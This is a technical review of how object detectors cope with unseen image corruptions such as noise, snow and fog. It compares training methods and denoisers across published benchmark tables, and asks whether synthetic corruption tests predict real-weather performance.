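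Both results can be right. The 2018 study shows that a network can learn to handle one type of noise well and learn almost nothing useful about another, but the 2020 study shows that a gentler training method can avoid this. Fine-tuning a detector with added noise is much closer to the 2020 method, since it starts from trained weights and keeps clean images in the training mix. It is therefore reasonable to expect some transfer between noise types. Neither study gives much reason to expect transfer to weather corruptions.

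The 2020 gains may be slightly too high, because Rusak and colleagues apparently chose σ = 0.5 by its results on ImageNet-C, which includes the unseen types. When they drew σ at random from the five ImageNet-C settings, accuracy on the 12 other corruptions rose by 2.9 points instead of 4.8, so the choice of σ doesn't explain the whole gain. However, the random settings did better on Gaussian noise itself, with 67% compared with 58%. A developer who tunes the noise strength on the seen corruption can therefore end up with a worse detector for the unseen ones.

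### Less reliance on fine detail

Gaussian noise overwhelms fine detail first, so a network trained on noisy images should learn to rely more on coarse patterns. Yin and colleagues use this to explain why noise training makes networks more robust to some corruptions and less robust to others. It should help with corruptions that damage fine detail, such as other noises and many kinds of blur, and hurt with those that mainly change coarse patterns, such as fog and low contrast.

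One experiment added noise with only coarse or only fine patterns to images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten categories. With the coarsest noise, a normally trained network made less than half as many errors as one trained with noise, but the noise-trained network did far better with fine noise.

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues kept a network from relying on fine detail by filtering that detail out of every input image. Without any noise training, the network got better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast. Noise training produces the same pattern, so this is good evidence that the loss of fine detail causes it.

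They also calculated how much of each corruption is fine detail. If X is the clean image, C(X) the corrupted one, and H a filter that keeps only fine detail, the fraction is

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖².

The double bars stand for the overall size of the change. Across the CIFAR-10 corruptions, noise training generally helped more when this fraction was higher.

The theory doesn't work in reverse, though. If noise training helps with corruptions of similar frequency, then training on coarse noise should help with fog. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", random noise with the same mixture of coarse and fine patterns as the benchmark's fog, and trained a network on it. Accuracy under the actual fog fell at every severity:

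| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Training on fog noise made the network more robust to coarse noise, but the gain did not carry over to fog. This is probably because fog fades the photo as well as adding a pattern, whereas fog noise only adds the pattern. Training on images with reduced contrast would probably help a detector cope with fog.

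The 2020 ImageNet results fit the theory fairly well. Apart from other types of noise, training with Gaussian noise helped most on glass blur (11 points), pixelation (10) and JPEG compression (9), all of which damage fine detail. Accuracy didn't change on contrast and fell by only 2 points on fog. The harm may have been small because half of the training images were clean, whereas Yin and colleagues added noise to every image.

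If losing fine detail lowers accuracy under fog, keeping some of it should help. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) introduced a method that adds Gaussian noise only inside a square patch of the photo. Rusak and colleagues list its accuracy under fog as 54%, 8 points above the standard network. The gain on noise was smaller than with full-image noise, and accuracy under snow fell from 33% to 30%. Rusak and colleagues copied these scores from the original paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. Still, the fog result suggests that noise training doesn't have to reduce accuracy under fog.

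### Similarity between training and test corruptions

A more general explanation is that training transfers to corruptions that look similar to a network. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this similarity as follows:

1. Take a classifier trained on ordinary images and record the output of its last hidden layer, φ(x), for each clean image x.
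2. Apply a change t to the images and calculate the average shift, f(t) = mean of φ(t(x)) − φ(x).
3. Do this for many random samples of the training changes, and average the shifts for the test corruption.
4. Find the training sample whose shift is closest to the test corruption's average shift. The distance between them is the minimal sample distance.

They use the closest sample instead of the average because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, they trained networks on different mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. The error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. This fits the result from Nabahirwa and colleagues, whose underwater detector improved a lot when only 10% of its training images were noisy.

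Mintun and colleagues then trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple image changes. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, a smaller distance tended to come with a lower error (rank correlation above 0.6). Brightness was one of the exceptions.

Two of the nine changes show how specific the benefit can be. "Solarize" creates bright pixels, as impulse noise does, and including it brought the training images much closer to impulse noise but hardly any closer to motion blur. Overlaying shifted copies of a photo produces something like motion blur, and it mainly brought the images closer to that corruption instead. An ordinary augmentation can therefore prepare a network for a benchmark corruption left out of training if the two look alike.

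Mintun and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over by creating new corruptions that were, by their measure, very different from the standard ones. Training methods designed for robustness did much worse on these. Some still beat ordinary training, so part of the gain carried over, but the methods were less robust than their scores on the standard corruptions suggested.

By this account, training on any of the three noises among the six corruptions should help with the other two, and the same should hold between haze and fog. Snow is harder to put in either group, since the standard program whitens the scene and adds streaks several pixels wide. This fits another experiment by Rusak and colleagues, who trained a second network to generate noise that would fool the classifier as often as possible. The classifier scored 36% under snow when each pixel's noise was independent, and 39%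 when the noise could form grains up to three pixels wide, which look more like flakes. It scored 44% under fog in both cases.

The main limitation is that calculating the distance requires examples of the test corruption. The distance can therefore explain a result on simulated snow, but it can't predict performance in conditions that nobody has simulated or photographed. The correlations also come from classifiers and very small images.

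### Detectors on unseen types

All four results in the transfer table are for classification, and they may not apply fully to detectors. Many detectors use the same ResNet-50 as a backbone, which is a reason to expect similar behaviour. But detectors must also place boxes precisely and find small objects, and both depend on fine detail.

*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* gives some evidence that this matters. It compares two RetinaNet detectors trained on COCO, one with noise over the whole image and one with noise in patches. Both reached 26.1 AP under Gaussian noise, compared with 11.6 for ordinary training. The detector trained on full-image noise was better on large objects and at looser IoU thresholds, and the one trained on patches was better on small objects and at stricter thresholds, as we would expect if full-image noise makes a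 detector rely more on coarse patterns. But the corrupted test used only Gaussian noise, so it doesn't fill any of the unseen cells.

Ofori-Oduro and Amer did test a detector on unseen types, but with a more elaborate training method than adding noise. For each training image they altered, they made 100 versions with one of the 15 standard corruptions. They then gave 75% of the image's pixels new values, each drawn at random from the range that pixel took in the 100 versions. They trained YOLOv4 on the clean PASCAL images plus half as many altered ones, then tested it on the benchmark's four validation types: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate. AP50 on clean images stayed at 83.3.

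| Test corruptions | AP50 before | AP50 after | Average perturbation loss before | Loss after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 types used in training | 52.5 | 62.0 | 30.8 | 21.3 | 31% |
| 4 unseen types | 63.1 | 68.8 | 20.2 | 14.6 | 28% |

The shares are almost equal, but this may overstate how well the gain carries over, because most of the unseen types closely resemble one of the 15 used in training. Speckle noise is similar to shot noise, for example, and Gaussian blur is similar to defocus blur.

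Speckle noise could account for most of the gain. An average gain of 5.6 points over four types is 22.5 points in total. Under shot noise at severity 3, AP50 rose by 17.6 points. If it rose as much under speckle noise, it would have risen by an average of only 1.6 points under the other three types. Ofori-Oduro and Amer report only the average over the four types, so we can't tell how well the training transfers to corruptions unlike noise. Stylized training, which uses none of these corruptions, raised that average by almost as much (4.8 points).

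In the same test, URIE's gain did not carry over to unseen corruptions. URIE is a separate network that cleans up an image before the detector processes it, and it was trained on the 15 standard corruptions. It raised AP50 by 5.6 points on those types but lowered it by 9.2 points on the four unseen ones.

### Indirect evidence on weather

The scores for individual corruptions give a hint about how noise training affects detectors in snow and fog. All 15 types supplied pixel values for the altered images, so none of them is unseen. But the program draws each pixel separately, which should break up smooth fog and long snow streaks into grain. The altered images probably look more like noise than weather. If so, we can compare the detector with the classifier that trained on Gaussian noise:

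| Test corruption | Share closed, YOLOv4 on COCO (AP50) | Share closed, ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 58% | 61% |
| Poisson (shot) noise | 59% | 65% |
| Salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise | 75% | 63% |
| Snow | 19% | 6% |
| Fog | 10% | −6% |

The pattern is similar. The detector recovers most of its loss under noise but little of it under weather, even though snow and fog contributed to its training images. On PASCAL at severity 3, its AP50 under snow fell by 0.5 points. The percentage of the loss recovered under fog isn't very informative, because the detector loses only 5.7 points under fog to begin with, and the gain was half a point.

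A mixture that included some information about snow and fog helped detectors very little with either, so training on noise seems unlikely to bring them large gains on weather. This evidence doesn't replace a held-out test.

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or blur in 0 to 100% of the images. They found that corrupting 10% of the images was enough for most of the benefit, but they measured this on test images with the same corruption as the training images.

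In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) trained a chest X-ray classifier with four types of noise, including Gaussian, Poisson and salt-and-pepper, and tested it on images from other hospitals. They measured performance by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. Over 31 runs, training with noise raised the average AUROC at the new hospitals from 0.827 to 0.879 but lowered it at the original ones from 0.886 to 0.858. So noise training can help with differences that the training didn't simulate. However, the study didn't test new types of weather, and its classifier didn't have to locate objects as a detector does.

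Filling much of the transfer table for detectors might not require more training. In a thesis, Yue fine-tuned seven detectors separately for each of the 15 standard corruptions. If the weights still exist, testing each fine-tuned version on the other 14 corruptions would fill every cell except those for haze, with impulse noise again substituting for salt-and-pepper noise.

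## What else improves robustness to unseen corruptions, and how does it compare?

Fine-tuning on noise does little for snow or fog, so a method that needs no examples of the test corruption would be more useful. The method with the strongest evidence is training on both the original photographs and repainted copies. This closes 12% to 24% of the gap on 15 unseen corruptions and barely lowers clean AP on two of three datasets. Averaging the weights of two detectors takes even fewer resources, but the evidence for it comes only from infrared images. Removing noise before detection works very well when the method suits the noise, but a poorly matched method can make detection worse.

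### Stylized training

Stylized training gives each training photo the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Michaelis and colleagues used AdaIN, a network that turns a photo into feature maps, adjusts each map's mean and spread to match those of the painting's corresponding map, and converts the result back into an image. Objects keep their outlines and positions, so the original boxes and labels still apply. But a dog's fur may be replaced by brushstrokes from a seascape. Since texture no longer predicts the class, the detector has to rely more on shape, which survives noise better than fine texture does.

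A detector that trains only on repainted images does badly on clean ones. Training on the originals plus one repainted copy of each avoids most of this harm. These are the results for Faster R-CNN, where the share of the gap closed is the rise in corrupted AP divided by the standard detector's loss:

| Test | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-C (AP50) | 80.5 → 80.4 | 48.6 → 56.2 | 24% |
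| COCO-C | 36.3 → 34.6 | 18.2 → 20.4 | 12% |
| Cityscapes-C | 36.4 → 36.3 | 12.2 → 17.2 | 21% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, visibility 600 m | 36.4 → 36.3 | 30.2 → 32.2 | 32% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, 300 m | 36.4 → 36.3 | 25.1 → 29.9 | 42% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, 150 m | 36.4 → 36.3 | 18.7 → 26.2 | 42% |

Training on repainted photos raises the detector's AP in the densest fog by 7.5 points, although the training set contained no foggy images. Training on Gaussian noise, by contrast, slightly lowered a classifier's accuracy in fog. The repainting may help because paintings differ in colour and contrast, so some of the repainted photos probably have the faded look of a foggy street.

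Ofori-Oduro and Amer repeated the method with YOLOv4 and got similar results. On PASCAL, AP50 on the 15 corruptions rose from 52.5 to 60.4, which closes 26% of the gap. On COCO, AP rose from 23.6 to 26.6, which closes 17%. Clean AP on COCO fell by 1.7 points, the same as for Faster R-CNN, so the method does seem to slightly reduce accuracy on clean COCO images.

Michaelis and colleagues describe the improvement as basically free. It needs no new labels and doesn't slow down the trained detector, but it does require repainting the whole training set, and it doubles the number of images in each epoch. If the number of epochs stayed the same, the detector also trained for twice as many steps. That could explain a little of the gain, but extra training on clear photos is unlikely to add 7.5 points in dense fog.

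Stylizing only the ImageNet photos used for pre-training is less effective. The best version for PASCAL-C, a backbone pre-trained on ordinary and stylized ImageNet together, raised AP50 from 45.7 to 50.6. On COCO-C, the same backbone raised AP by only half a point.

### Other changes to the training images

Ordinary augmentation barely helps with corruptions. Ofori-Oduro and Amer removed YOLOv4's usual CutMix augmentation and then added five common methods one at a time:

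| Augmentation | What it does | Change in clean AP50 | Change in AP50 on 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | pastes a patch of one photo into another | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| AugMix | blends several altered copies of a photo | −1.5 | +1.1 |
| Mosaic | joins four photos into one | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| MixUp | blends two photos | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Random erasing | covers part of the photo with random values | +0.7 | −0.5 |

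The starting score was 50.5, so even CutMix closes only 6% of the gap. Mosaic is standard in many YOLO training recipes, but its effect here is so small that it probably doesn't explain the large YOLO models' lead over Faster R-CNN in the aerial test.

Ofori-Oduro and Amer's own method, which replaces pixels with values drawn from corrupted copies, reaches an AP50 of 68.8 on the four validation corruptions, compared with 67.9 for stylized training. Each method's average on the 15 standard corruptions had a standard deviation of about 0.5 across five training runs, so a difference of 0.9 could easily be due to chance. Stylized training was also at a disadvantage because it used no corruptions closely similar to those in the test.

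A smaller version of the experiment gives better evidence of transfer. When the pixel method used only four corruption types (one each from noise, blur, weather and digital), it still raised AP50 on PASCAL by 6.9 points, compared with 9.5 for all 15. If AP50 had not improved on the other 11 types, it would have had to rise by an average of 26 points on the four. Even the full method did not raise it that much on any single corruption at severity 3. So AP50 must have improved on some types left out of training, though perhaps only on those very similar to the four.

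Generating images for the pixel method is slow. Each image takes between 2 and 28 seconds depending on the corruption, and about 6 seconds on average. At that rate, altering half of COCO's training images one after another would take four days. The images can then be reused for any detector.

### Adversarial contrastive learning

Kotyan and Vargas train with adversarial examples instead of corruptions. They make one from every training image and train the network on both versions with two penalties. One is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The other, a contrastive loss, grows when the internal features of an image and its altered copy differ, or when those of unrelated images are too similar. They aim to teach the network to ignore small changes in general.

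They tested Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, a collection of American driving scenes, with the 15 standard corruptions and the four validation types:

| Test images | Standard AP | New AP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.0 | 47.9 | +4.9 |
| All 19 corruptions | 31.1 | 36.7 | +5.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.8 | 33.8 | +7.9 |
| Poisson (shot) noise | 26.9 | 33.9 | +7.1 |
| Impulse noise | 24.6 | 31.1 | +6.6 |
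| Snow | 38.1 | 28.0 | −10.1 |
| Fog | 33.3 | 27.2 | −6.1 |

The method closes 47% of the original gap over all 19 corruption types, but clean AP rose almost as much as corrupted AP, so the average perturbation loss fell only from 11.9 to 11.2 points. Either the new training mostly produced a better detector overall, or the standard one had not trained for long enough.

Over the five noise and weather corruptions in the table, average AP rises by only 1.1 points, because losses in snow and fog cancel most of the gains on noise. Kotyan and Vargas suggest that snow and fog differ most from the small changes in training, and that they can hide small objects completely. Hidden objects can't explain the drop, since the standard detector faced the same ones. The difference from the training changes is a better explanation, but it doesn't explain why AP fell in fog and rose by 14 points under reduced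 contrast, when fog also reduces contrast.

Training also takes at least about three times the usual computation per step. Finding an adversarial change requires at least one extra forward and backward pass through the network, and the network then trains on two images instead of one.

### Averaging the weights of two detectors

Plain fine-tuning can make a detector less robust even as its clean AP improves. *WiSE-OD* shows this with detectors trained on COCO's colour photos and then fine-tuned on clean infrared images. Fine-tuning optimises the detector only for a small, uniform dataset, so it can alter the weights that encode the more general features learned from COCO.

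The remedy is to take each weight in the COCO detector and the corresponding weight in the fine-tuned one, and average them:

θ = (1 − λ) θ_COCO + λ θ_fine-tuned, with λ = 0.5.

Blending the two networks' weights is possible because fine-tuning started from the COCO weights, so each weight still has much the same function in both networks. The blend is a single detector of the original size and needs no further training.

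The following AP50 scores are for Faster R-CNN at corruption severity 5 on LLVIP, a set of infrared surveillance images of pedestrians. In the "frozen backbone" version, fine-tuning changed only the detection head.

| | COCO detector | Fine-tuned | Frozen backbone | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.2 | 93.7 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 59.2 | 67.5 | 75.1 | 86.7 |
| Snow | 33.7 | 13.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
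| Fog | 59.6 | 50.9 | 87.1 | 84.5 |
| Low contrast | 47.5 | 0.0 | 51.5 | 10.6 |
| Mean of 14 corruptions | 41.0 | 56.4 | 71.0 | 75.1 |

Fine-tuning adds 22 points on clean images but loses 20 in snow and eliminates detection at low contrast. Freezing the backbone prevents both losses, which supports the idea that changes to the backbone cause them. Noise-augmented fine-tuning differs because the early layers need to adapt. The blend has the best clean score and recovers most of what fine-tuning lost, except at low contrast.

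The gains are smaller on FLIR-C, a set of infrared images taken from a car and corrupted at severity 2. With RetinaNet, *WiSE-OD* reports a rise in AP50 from 26.5 to 34.3 under Gaussian noise and from 8.3 to 11.1 under snow. The snow gain is only about one and a half times the spread between repeated runs, and a detector with an AP50 of 11 is still useless in snow. Over all 14 corruptions, the blend closes 9% of the gap. The detector improves on both clean and corrupted images, but clean AP50 rises more, from 73.4 to 77.3, so the average loss from corruption grows by 1.3 points. Freezing the backbone lowers RetinaNet's corrupted average on FLIR-C from 42.7 to 36.7.

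Equal weighting isn't always best. On LLVIP, a blend with only 10% of the fine-tuned weights scores 58.4 at low contrast, versus 10.6 for the equal blend. *WiSE-OD* still uses the equal blend (λ = 0.5) in its main comparison, because choosing λ based on the test corruptions would let them influence the detector.

These results don't transfer directly to a standard COCO detector tested on COCO photos, because much of the benefit comes from undoing damage caused by adapting the detector to infrared. Blending a standard detector with a noise-tuned version of itself would be more relevant, and might recover lost clean AP while keeping some of the robustness. *WiSE-OD* doesn't test this, but the experiment would take little compute.

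### Cleaning the image first

A denoiser can remove the noise before the image reaches an unchanged detector. Hasegawa and Katano (2026), in *PERSTAT*, compared 14 learned restoration networks with a simple median filter and a new method of their own. They used 539 frames from KITTI street scenes with noise at severity 3. The detector was Faster R-CNN, and the correct boxes were the ones it had drawn itself on the clean frames, so its clean score is 100 by definition. These are AP50 scores for some of the methods:

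| Before detection | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | Clean | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.6 | 27.4 | 100 | – |
| Median filter | 28.9 | 72.6 | 78.5 | 4 ms |
| DRUNet | 49.0 | 25.2 | 98.5 | 23 ms |
| SCUNet | 47.2 | 40.8 | 89.5 | 71 ms |
| Shift-Net | 56.4 | 33.5 | 97.9 | 914 ms |
| PERSTAT | 28.4 | 94.4 | 99.96 | 331 ms |

DRUNet was trained on Gaussian noise and handles it well, but under impulse noise it gives worse results than no denoising. The median filter works well on impulse noise but poorly on Gaussian noise, because it relies on intact neighbouring pixels and Gaussian noise doesn't leave any. On clean frames, the median filter blurs detail and lowers the score by more than 20 points.

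Hasegawa and Katano also fed the restored images to a small driving network that chooses among four actions. Under impulse noise, the network kept fewer of its original decisions with nine of the 14 learned restorers than with no restoration. By contrast, only two of the 14 made the detector score lower than it did on the untreated images. The detection result deserves more weight because the driving network was hardly better than chance even on clean frames.

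PERSTAT uses no training data. It estimates how much Gaussian and impulse noise an image contains, repairs damaged colour values, and then smooths the image according to that estimate. Its excellent score under impulse noise is probably largely due to the benchmark corrupting each colour channel separately. At severity 3, only about one pixel in 1,400 loses all three colour values, so PERSTAT can nearly always use an intact channel to reconstruct a damaged one. If the noise hit whole pixels instead, 9% of them would have no intact channel, and PERSTAT would have to fill them in from their neighbours.

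Under Gaussian noise, PERSTAT makes images look cleaner (PSNR rises from 16.1 to 23.5 dB) but makes detection worse, with the share of nearby objects missed rising from 26% to 40%. Hasegawa and Katano think the smoothing erases small objects. A denoiser's image-quality score is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help a detector.

The same problem appears across a wider range of corruptions. Ofori-Oduro and Amer tested YOLOv4 with the denoiser DeepN applied to its input images. DeepN raised AP50 by about 5 points on the three noise corruptions but lowered the average over all 15 corruptions from 52.5 to 41.5, so AP50 on the other 12 must have fallen by about 15 points on average. URIE's failure on unseen corruptions fits this pattern.

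Retraining the detector on denoised images might seem to solve this, because the detector could get used to the denoiser's side effects. *Evaluating the Impact of Gaussian Noise on YOLO-Based Object Detection* (2026) tried it with five YOLO models and 1,339 photos of people and human-like objects such as statues. The paper concludes that the procedure recovers much of the lost accuracy, but its own averages contradict this. AP50 is lower than without denoising for all five denoisers:

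| Denoiser | Change in AP50 |
|---|---|
| BM3D (averages similar patches) | −0.5 |
| Gaussian filter | −0.9 |
| DnCNN (a network that estimates the noise and subtracts it) | −1.3 |
| Autoencoder with tuned settings | −3.2 |
| Autoencoder (compresses and rebuilds the image) | −3.5 |

The scores without denoising match those of the original detectors, so changing nothing appears to have been the best option. Denoising also had little accuracy to recover, because even the strongest noise (σ of 30 on the 0–255 scale, about severity 2) lowered YOLOv8m's AP50 by only 3.1 points. A denoiser might help more under heavier noise, but this study provides no evidence of that.

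### Choosing between the methods

For a detector that must handle unknown corruptions, training on stylized copies is the best starting point after a stronger backbone. Two research groups have found gains with different detectors, and the method also helps in simulated fog. Adding some noisy images is a reasonable next step because they improve robustness to noise more than stylized copies do, but none of these studies tests the combination.

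In the table below, only methods with the same letter can be ranked against each other, because they share a protocol. "Before" is the standard detector, except in tests E and F, where it is the detector after plain fine-tuning. Test H, which covers Gaussian and impulse noise together, isn't a strict test of unseen corruptions because PERSTAT has separate steps for these two noises.

| Test | Method | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Share closed | Added cost |
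|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: PASCAL, YOLOv4, 4 types (AP50) | Stylized copies | 83.3 → 83.9 | 63.1 → 67.9 | 24% | repainting, more training images |
| A | Randomly drawn pixels | 83.3 → 83.3 | 63.1 → 68.8 | 28% | about 6 s per new image, 50% more training images |
| A | URIE | not reported | 63.1 → 53.9 | −46% | extra network for every image |
| B: PASCAL-C, Faster R-CNN (AP50) | Stylized copies | 80.5 → 80.4 | 48.6 → 56.2 | 24% | repainting, twice the training images |
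| C: COCO-C, Faster R-CNN | Stylized copies | 36.3 → 34.6 | 18.2 → 20.4 | 12% | same as B |
| D: Cityscapes-C, Faster R-CNN | Stylized copies | 36.4 → 36.3 | 12.2 → 17.2 | 21% | same as B |
| E: FLIR-C, RetinaNet (AP50) | Weight averaging | 73.4 → 77.3 | 42.7 → 45.4 | 9% | almost none |
| F: LLVIP-C, Faster R-CNN (AP50) | Weight averaging | 93.7 → 96.1 | 56.4 → 75.1 | 50% | almost none |
| F | Frozen backbone | 93.7 → 91.8 | 56.4 → 71.0 | 39% | none |
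| G: BDD100K, Faster R-CNN, 19 types | Adversarial contrastive learning | 43.0 → 47.9 | 31.1 → 36.7 | 47% | at least 3 times the computation per training step |
| H: KITTI, Faster R-CNN, 2 noises (AP50) | Median filter | 100 → 78.5 | 29.8 → 50.9 | 30% | 4 ms per frame |
| H | Shift-Net | 100 → 97.9 | 29.8 → 44.9 | 22% | 914 ms per frame |
| H | PERSTAT | 100 → 99.96 | 29.8 → 61.4 | 45% | 331 ms per frame |

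## Do results on synthetic corruptions predict results in real weather?

A synthetic test could predict how many AP points a detector will lose in real weather, show which of several detectors will do best there, or supply training images for real conditions. A simulation can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. The evidence that synthetic tests predict the size of the loss is poor, and the evidence that they rank detectors correctly is mixed. Training on simulated conditions often improves results on real images, but the gains range from almost nothing to about 25 points.

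### Predicting the size of the loss

Michaelis and colleagues included real weather in their 2019 study. The photographs in BDD100K, the American driving collection, carry tags for weather and time of day. The researchers trained one Faster R-CNN only on clear-weather photos and another only on daytime photos:

| Trained on | Tested on | AP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | clear | 27.8 | – |
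| Clear weather | rainy | 27.6 | −0.2 |
| Clear weather | snowy | 23.6 | −4.2 |
| Daytime | day | 30.0 | – |
| Daytime | night | 21.5 | −8.5 |

The researchers warn that the "rainy" photos often show only wet roads, which may be why rain looks harmless here. The detector lost 15% of its score on the snowy photos, and Kotyan and Vargas's standard Faster R-CNN lost 11% on the same collection under the benchmark's computed snow. The two losses seem close, but neither corresponds to a known amount of snow, because the weather tag doesn't record how heavily it was snowing and the computed loss depends on the severity setting.

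Severity levels from 1 to 5 don't correspond to any particular weather, so no measurement in real weather can confirm or refute a result such as "severity 3 lowers a detector's score by ten points". *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a toolkit for testing camera-tracking software, uses physical units instead, such as metres of visibility in fog.

Foggy Cityscapes also specifies its fog in physical units, as visibility in metres. Michaelis and colleagues include Faster R-CNN's drop from 36.4 to 18.7 AP at 150 m visibility in their results on natural distortions, but the fog is simulated. Because Cityscapes-C is also simulated, agreement between results on the two datasets wouldn't show that either predicts performance in real fog.

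Simulated darkness can lower detectors' scores far less than real darkness does. In *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness*, Premakumara, Jalaian and colleagues (2023) darkened COCO photos with a brightness factor of 0.2, which lowered four detectors' scores by 3.2 to 4.5 points. On ExDark, a collection of real low-light photos, the same detectors scored 14.1 to 32.1 points lower than on COCO, a gap four to nine times as large. The two collections show different scenes, which must explain part of the difference. But a darkened photo also keeps the low noise of the bright original, whereas a camera in the dark records a weak signal with a lot of noise.

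The low-light corruption by Vinaykumar and Kamasani includes that noise. It undoes the camera's brightness curve, reduces the light, adds sensor noise and reapplies the curve. The strongest setting leaves 4.5% of the light, which they compare to a dim dusk exposure. At this setting, all three of their detectors found nobody in either of two sets of drone photos. To check this result, they ran YOLOv11 on 300 real night photos taken from drones, and it found 2 of 759 people.

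The agreement is striking, but darkness may not be the only reason the detector missed most of the people in the night photos. Those photos show artificially lit city streets, while the detector had trained on staged rescue scenes, so it might also have missed most of the people in daytime photos of the same streets. Vinaykumar and Kamasani list a test on such daytime photos as the first check to add.

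Their results also show that the loss from a simulated corruption may not be the same even on another set of photos. The strongest rain barely affected YOLOv11's recall on one dataset but lowered it from 0.769 to 0.056 on the other. The program that adds the corruptions makes rain streaks and motion blur longer in larger images, but most people in both datasets are between 32 and 96 pixels. The strongest motion blur is 16 pixels long in the smaller photos and 100 pixels long in the larger ones, where it is longer than most of the people.

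### What real photographs measure

Real bad-weather photos avoid the simulation problem, but they usually can't isolate the effect of the weather. Mao, Chen and colleagues, in *COCO-O*, collected six kinds of unusual web images showing COCO's 80 classes. One kind is photos taken in rain, snow and fog, of which there are 961, and the other five are paintings, sketches, cartoons, tattoos and handmade objects.

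Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scores 37.4 AP on ordinary COCO photos and 25.1 on the weather photos, so it keeps 67% of its AP. On COCO-C, a similar detector keeps 50%, averaged over all 15 corruptions. Most of those corruptions aren't weather, so the lower figure doesn't show that COCO-C exaggerates the harm done by weather. The loss of 12.3 points on real photos is also partly due to other differences between the photos, since a web search for dogs in fog finds different dogs, poses and backgrounds from those in COCO. There is no clear-weather version of each photo for comparison.

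The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists several differences between synthetic and real images, including cameras, backgrounds and the arrangement of the scene. Sets of real photos also differ from one another in these ways.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *XWOD*, cover more extreme conditions, with 10,010 real traffic photos and 42,924 labelled objects. These are the results for YOLOv11m, in per cent:

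| Condition | AP50 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 69.0 | 75 | 58 |
| Rain | 60.5 | 62 | 62 |
| Flooding | 42.9 | 53 | 44 |
| Snow | 38.5 | 70 | 32 |
| Haze, sand or dust | 29.9 | 39 | 35 |
| Fog | 23.5 | 66 | 22 |
| Wildfire | 17.9 | 61 | 15 |

None of these scores shows how much the weather lowered accuracy, because the dataset has no matching clear photos. The detector was also trained on XWOD images, so its training covered all seven conditions. The order of the conditions is also uncertain. Tornadoes probably rank as the easiest because a photo that shows one has to be fairly clear. Only 306 photos show fog, and about 70 of those are in the test set. The snow photos contain about one motorcycle and one bicycle among 5,599 objects. If either is in the test set, the detector's result on that single object counts as much towards the class average as its results on all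 the cars.

Simulations seem to predict how detectors fail in fog and snow better than how often they fail. In real fog and snow, YOLOv11m's precision is higher than in rain, but its recall is much lower, and it misses most of the objects. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) found the same pattern in synthetic tests of drone detectors, using pairs of computer-generated scenes that differ only in weather or season. Snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the share of false detections hardly changed.

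Labelling also differs between real and simulated tests. XWOD's annotators left out heavily obscured objects because they couldn't identify them with confidence, so missing a car that real fog has hidden completely doesn't lower a detector's score. In simulated fog, the label comes from the clear photo, so missing the same car does lower the score. For this reason alone, even a perfect simulation could produce a larger drop in score than real fog.

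### Ranking detectors

A benchmark can misjudge the size of every loss and still help a developer choose a detector, as long as it puts the candidates in the right order. Five of the designs that Michaelis and colleagues tested on COCO-C also appear in COCO-O. The two studies used separately trained copies, so the clean scores differ slightly:

| Detector | Clean AP, 2019 | COCO-C | Clean AP, COCO-O study | Real weather photos |
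|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 40.1 | 22.3 | 41.2 | 31.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 39.4 | 30.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 27.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 37.4 | 25.1 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 36.5 | 25.9 |

The COCO-C ranking matches the real-weather ranking except for the last two detectors, which score within a point of each other on both tests. COCO-C also correctly predicts that Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 beats Cascade R-CNN in real weather, even though Cascade R-CNN scores higher on clean photos. This fits the earlier finding that a better backbone helps more under corruption than a better head. Five detectors from two closely related families are a small sample, though.

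For segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, there is a larger comparison. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on its corrupted version at severity 3. They then tested the same networks on ACDC, a collection of real street photos taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. A correlation of 1 would mean that the synthetic scores predict the real ones perfectly, up to a fixed scale:

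| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

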